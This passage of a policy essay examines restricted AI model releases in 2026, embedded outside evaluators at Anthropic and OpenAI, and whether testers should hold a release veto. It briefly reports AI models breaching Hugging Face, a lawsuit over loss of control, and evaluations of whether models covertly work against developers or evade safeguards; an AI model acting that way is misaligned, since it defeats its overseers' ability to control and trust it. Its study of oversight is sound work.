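The order also doesn't specify what happens if government testers find something alarming. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. A developer in the programme could therefore receive alarming results on day 29 and still go ahead with its partners on day 31. But the government has other powers, as the export order against Anthropic showed, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the word "voluntary".

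The order covers models that meet a secret threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat similar models alike. The order also doesn't require a comparison with products already on sale. That is reasonable for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a weakness if officials used the same test to decide which models to restrict.

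### GPT-5.6 and about 20 customers

Agencies had 60 days to design the process, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before they finished. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, according to The Information.

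The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that Sol, the strongest version, had not crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself.

So the decision to limit the preview to those companies came from the government's request, not from a threshold or a comparison. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases because benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That is true of every model, so a developer who relied on this reason alone would never know when to stop waiting.

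OpenAI used the preview to find out whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, by blocking requests or by pausing an answer while a second model reviewed it. Twenty companies are enough to answer that question, because companies doing real work will find such problems within days. They are much less likely to find out how the safeguards hold up against a determined criminal. To test that, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks.

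According to Quartz, the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The White House then cleared the launch, and OpenAI set it for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited stage had lasted 13 days.

### Google's Argon

Google did the same on 30 September, when it gave Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and withheld it from the public to prevent hackers from misusing it. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who wrote that releasing "frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach". Google also gave the US government early access and promised to collect testers' feedback before a wider release.

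In its public explanation, as reported, Google used the phrase "at this level" but did not name a threshold. According to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), a Google spokesperson considered Argon comparable to OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on key coding and hacking tests. If intruders could already use models of that strength, holding back another would have changed little. The decision looks like general caution, at a time when restricted launches had become normal and the government expected to see models early.

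Google had announced no date for public release, but it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). This stage had also lasted 13 days. Free users of the Gemini app still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. A paywall gives a company a payment record for each user, but criminals can also pay for subscriptions.

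The early testers had used Argon to find a flaw that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Other advanced models had missed it. This is good evidence that Argon helps defenders. It is also a better reason for the delay than Google's benchmark scores, because it shows that Argon could find something the public models hadn't.

### Should a government choose the customers?

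The government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview went beyond the voluntary process that Trump had signed. Quartz describes the result as a government-curated access list. Company and press accounts differ somewhat on how much of the choosing the government did. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants, while OpenAI's announcement mentions only that the company had shared their names with the government.

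Officials need only see the list to warn a developer about a partner whose network foreign spies have entered, which the developer could hardly discover alone. If they also approve each name, they can favour their friends and punish their critics, and a rejected company may never learn why. For 13 days, about 20 companies had a tool that their competitors couldn't buy, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the administration is not picking winners and losers.

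OpenAI doesn't want this access process to become the long-term default. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Both companies would benefit commercially from less interference, but they are right about the procedure. Officials could publish the conditions a partner must meet, give a reason for each refusal, and let the restriction lapse on a fixed date unless they produce new evidence.

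### The cost to defenders left outside

Delaying a release also harms people. OpenAI objected that the limited preview kept its best tools from those who defend computer systems. A hospital's security team has to work without the model until the public release, while attackers may be using a weaker one.

The objection is strongest when the partners protect only their own networks. Glasswing's partners include companies whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, hundreds of millions of people become safer without using the model, but only once they install the repair. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, so a head start for the largest companies may do little for a small clinic with old machines.

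A developer can use its partners' records to estimate whether delaying wider release any longer is worthwhile. If the partners are still repairing important flaws faster than they find them, another two weeks of restricted access will reduce the number left for attackers to exploit. Once repairs slow down, or a rival sells an equally capable model, the delay mainly hurts defenders who still lack access. Neither 13-day stage was long enough to show much of this, because major software repairs often take longer than that to write, test and install.

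### Favoured firms

Early access is also worth money. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and better at programming than any other model Anthropic had tested, so a partner could in principle have used it to build products before competitors had access. Large, well-known companies are easier to vet than small ones and often already have contracts with the developer.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lets partners give access only to their own security, incident-response and intrusion-testing teams. Partners must track each employee's use and may not share or resell access. Google also runs background checks on the organisations that apply. Limiting what partners may do with the model protects competitors better than limiting only who the partners are, but Google has to trust the partners' own tracking to enforce those limits.

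Open applications also help. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners in April, but since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the original partners have moved into the same scheme. The June executive order directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations have nobody to check 50 suspected flaws, so a developer that wants them in an early stage should offer staff time along with access.

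### Weights that nobody can recall

Each of the 2026 decisions was reversible because the developer kept the model on computers that it or a cloud company controlled. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 the day the order arrived and later restore it with a better filter. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have achieved nothing, and the new filter would have protected only the people who chose to install it.

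The same episode is an argument for publishing weights. Customers around the world lost a product they had built into their work, without warning and for reasons unrelated to them. A company with its own copy of a model can't lose it that way, and nobody can change it without the company's knowledge. For most models, those benefits are a good reason to publish.

They are a weak reason once a model is above a capability threshold, because a mistaken release of weights is permanent, while a mistaken suspension loses only 19 days. Testers must also judge the model by what people will be able to do with it years later, with better training methods and tools than exist at the time of the decision. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore first run the same model as a hosted service, through every other stage, and wait long enough for slow kinds of misuse to surface while the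 decision can still be changed.

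## Who tests, who decides and how much time they have

Rules for widening access have no effect unless someone runs the tests and someone acts on the results. If the people who built the system do both, they can easily end up scoring a bad result as a tolerable one. Suppose 20 of release 4's 48 errors at the depot are borderline, such as a leaking seal that one mechanic would file under hydraulics and another under landing gear. An engineer who has spent a year on the tool might, in good faith, count all 20 as correct, which would raise its score from 76% to 86%.

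The person who decides shouldn't run the test either. A depot manager who has promised headquarters a new tool by spring will be tempted to write a test report that supports installing it. Testers seldom know how badly the depot needs a replacement or what else it could buy with the money. With Predator, the Pentagon's testers did their job by reporting the faults, and commanders who needed live video did theirs by deciding to use the aircraft anyway.

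### The Pentagon's test office

Until the 1980s, the US armed forces largely tested their own weapons and reported the results. Members of Congress suspected that officers whose careers depended on a weapon were arranging easy tests and passing on favourable summaries. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which later evaluated Predator and the P-8A.

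The President nominates the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, has access to the department's records, and isn't responsible for developmental testing. The director also sends Congress an annual report. The armed forces run most operational tests, but the director's office approves the plans for major programmes, can send observers, and writes its own assessment. This allowed the office to find Predator ineffective when the Air Force's testers found it effective.

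A major programme must wait for the director's report before full production, but the director's office cannot veto production. The National Research Council observed that test results alone have rarely ended a critical programme. The Secretary of Defense did cancel the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, in 1985 because tests showed too little improvement for the cost. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

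The office's influence therefore depends on who reads its reports. Congress can withhold money, commanders can plan around known faults, and a contractor may fix a fault sooner once a senator has asked about it.

### Fewer people to watch 173 programmes

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its workforce and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO reported in June 2026 that the office had cut its civilian staff heavily, including the action officers who each follow particular weapon programmes. The office had also abolished its senior deputy director positions and created a technical director and a team for space and strategic weapons.

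The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Action officers told GAO they now had more programmes to follow, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

Those officers have an interest in saying that the cuts went too far. It may take years to find out whether they are right, because undocumented faults are hard to count. They also worried that the armed forces could use the rapid prototyping and fielding pathway to avoid some tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

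The case for the cuts is that testing also takes time, and troops use the old equipment for every extra month of review. GAO accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But "redundant" is a risky standard for this office, because an independent check always repeats a judgement somebody else made.

### A new model within 30 days

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for the Pentagon to be able to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He accepted some risk from imperfect models because he considered moving too slowly the greater danger.

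Testers who have prepared can do a good deal in 30 days. On the first day, they can record the configuration, run thousands of stored tasks through the old and new models, and start reading the regressions. Over the next two weeks, 30 typical users could each do ten tasks with each model while specialists try to trick the new one. If users succeed on about 80% of tasks, the user trial would measure the difference between the models' success rates to within about six percentage points. It would still have a 55% chance of missing a dangerous failure that occurs once in 500 tasks, because users would do only 300 tasks with the new model (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). The remaining time would go to security approval, analysis and rehearsing the return to the old model.

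A one-month test is too short for a large field exercise against an opposing force, or to show how people will behave after half a year, when they may have stopped checking the model's answers. But the model would often be replaced before a six-month test ended.

Thirty days seems enough to test a model that summarises letters, but far too little for one that proposes targets. For riskier jobs, the Pentagon could still keep to its timetable by giving the model to one office on day 30 and widening access as results come in. Early access under June's executive order won't necessarily help, because the government uses it to test the model's hacking ability, which is a poor predictor of whether supply clerks can work with the model.

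### METR inside Anthropic

Frontier developers have begun to let outside testers into their offices, on terms the two sides negotiate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

The first such team comes from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access*, a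 Reuters report. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, needs the company's approval.

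In an earlier project, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

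Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the missing details could help other companies speed up too, which would worsen the risks. That is plausible, but it means readers have to trust METR's conclusion based on its reputation.

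The project was separate from the new arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Narrower categories of redaction should help, though they may well cover facts about training.

METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

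Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies provide access and free use of their models.

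Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't dismiss them. But METR can leave and explain why, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has advertised the arrangement. This gives METR some influence, at least while the public is paying attention.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work on AI safety, and the terms of their agreements differ considerably.

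According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

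METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

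Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check. He also pointed out that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was one of the main purposes Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

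Critics objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee outside Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report will probably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

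Time has been as scarce as access. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions and the final launch candidates of o3, a 2025 model. METR nevertheless complained that it had relatively little time to test the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site in all. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

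Developers also want time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify when a model on sale misleads its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

### Government institutes

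Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, mostly get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a nonprofit lacks. AI companies don't pay their salaries, but their funding depends on politicians, who may want good relations with the industry.

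Neither institute can block a release by its own authority. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Tester | Access | Time | Right to publish | Developer's power to redact | Tester's power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk teams | Ongoing | Yes, without approval | Narrow, predefined categories | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | None |
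| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from one training run | One initial phase | Yes, within the agreed scope | Confidential information | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected internal tests | Six weeks | Yes, except on internal-only models | Non-public information | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Continuing collaboration | Some findings | Confidential information | None |
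| AISI | Models supplied voluntarily, sometimes with safeguards off | Varies by release | Publishes selected results | Depends on the agreement | None |
| CAISI | Models supplied voluntarily | Varies; the whole GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days | Publishes selected results | Depends on the agreement | None; other agencies may act |

Open-weight models are an exception to most of this, because anyone can download and test them. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Nobody could have edited the results, but METR couldn't see how the companies had trained the models.

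Governments have other ways to stop a model. The Commerce Department's order took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. These powers mostly take effect after a model is in use, and none requires an independent test report before release.

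Assessments can be scheduled at regular intervals instead of being tied to releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically. This can reveal dangers in a model that staff use for months before its launch. But a fixed schedule may miss a model released a week after an assessment ends, so it works best alongside a check of each major release.

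### What early access improves and weakens

The National Research Council wanted government testers to have early access to all of a contractor's data, including test plans, early results and simulations. Contractors often treated this data as proprietary. The council proposed settling the terms of access in the development contract, before either side knew what the data would show.

Such data can make a small test far more likely to find a fault. Thirty random tasks will usually miss a fault that affects one task in a hundred. If the developer's records correctly show that the fault is confined to a particular tenth of the tasks, one in ten of those tasks will fail, and 30 tasks drawn from that group will miss the fault only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). But if the records identify the wrong group, all 30 tasks will miss it, so testers should always include some tasks chosen at random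 from the full set.

The committee acknowledged that the Pentagon may have discouraged such cooperation for fear of compromising its testers' independence. Testers who suggest a repair will find it awkward to report later that it failed. They may also soften a criticism to keep their access, or because they have become friendly with the engineers after months of working together.

Funding is also a problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announces that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Accenture makes money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want public confidence in the models.

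Some of these problems can be fixed. One team could help the developer find faults while another uses the same data to write the verdict. An evaluator's agreement with a developer could run for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short. Developers could also pay into a shared fund that someone else distributes, so that no evaluator loses income by annoying a particular company.

### Leaving the decision with developers

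Developers know their models best and can act fastest. A developer that finds a dangerous jailbreak can change a filter within an hour, whereas an agency may take weeks to agree on a response. Anthropic stresses that using evaluators doesn't reduce its own responsibility for safety. If an agency had to approve each release, the company could later defend itself after a disaster by pointing to the approval.

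Regulators also have more incentive to hold a model back than to approve it. The public will blame an official who approves a harmful model, but hardly anyone will notice the patients or engineers who would have benefited from one the official held back. The power to approve models also carries the risk of favouritism that the GPT-5.6 preview raised, and the Fable 5 order shows that a government can act on weak evidence.

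False alarms would be common even if officials were honest. Suppose one release in 20 is too dangerous to sell, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For every 20 releases, the agency would block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of its vetoes would be mistakes.

### Giving an outsider the veto

A company that decides whether to release its own system collects the revenue, while people outside the company bear much of the harm. Competition makes this worse, because a careful developer that waits may lose customers to a careless one. Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds, as OpenAI was doing after it had built GPT-6 Astra.

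Many mistaken vetoes may be worth accepting. With the figures above, the veto prevents more harm than it causes if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as blocking a safe one (1.9/0.8). If only one release in 1,000 is dangerous, the required ratio rises to about 125. The harm from help with a biological weapon could easily exceed either ratio, but the harm from bad spreadsheet advice would not, so a veto makes sense only for models near a severe capability threshold.

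An evaluator without a veto needs to report to someone who has one. The Pentagon's test office has no veto, and people often cite its four decades of useful work as an argument for relying on information alone. But its reports go to a Secretary who can cancel a programme and a Congress that controls the money. METR's reports on Anthropic go to the public, and the company still decides what to release.

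The rule on limited production could be adapted to frontier models. A developer whose model may have crossed a severe threshold would have to wait for an independent report before general release, and the full report would go to a public body with the power to stop the release. The assessors would have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that they couldn't block a model by working slowly, and someone would have to hire enough testers to meet it. The public body would have to name the threshold, publish reasons for any restrictions and give them an expiry date, as with any government limit on early access. Otherwise the developer would decide whether to release the model.
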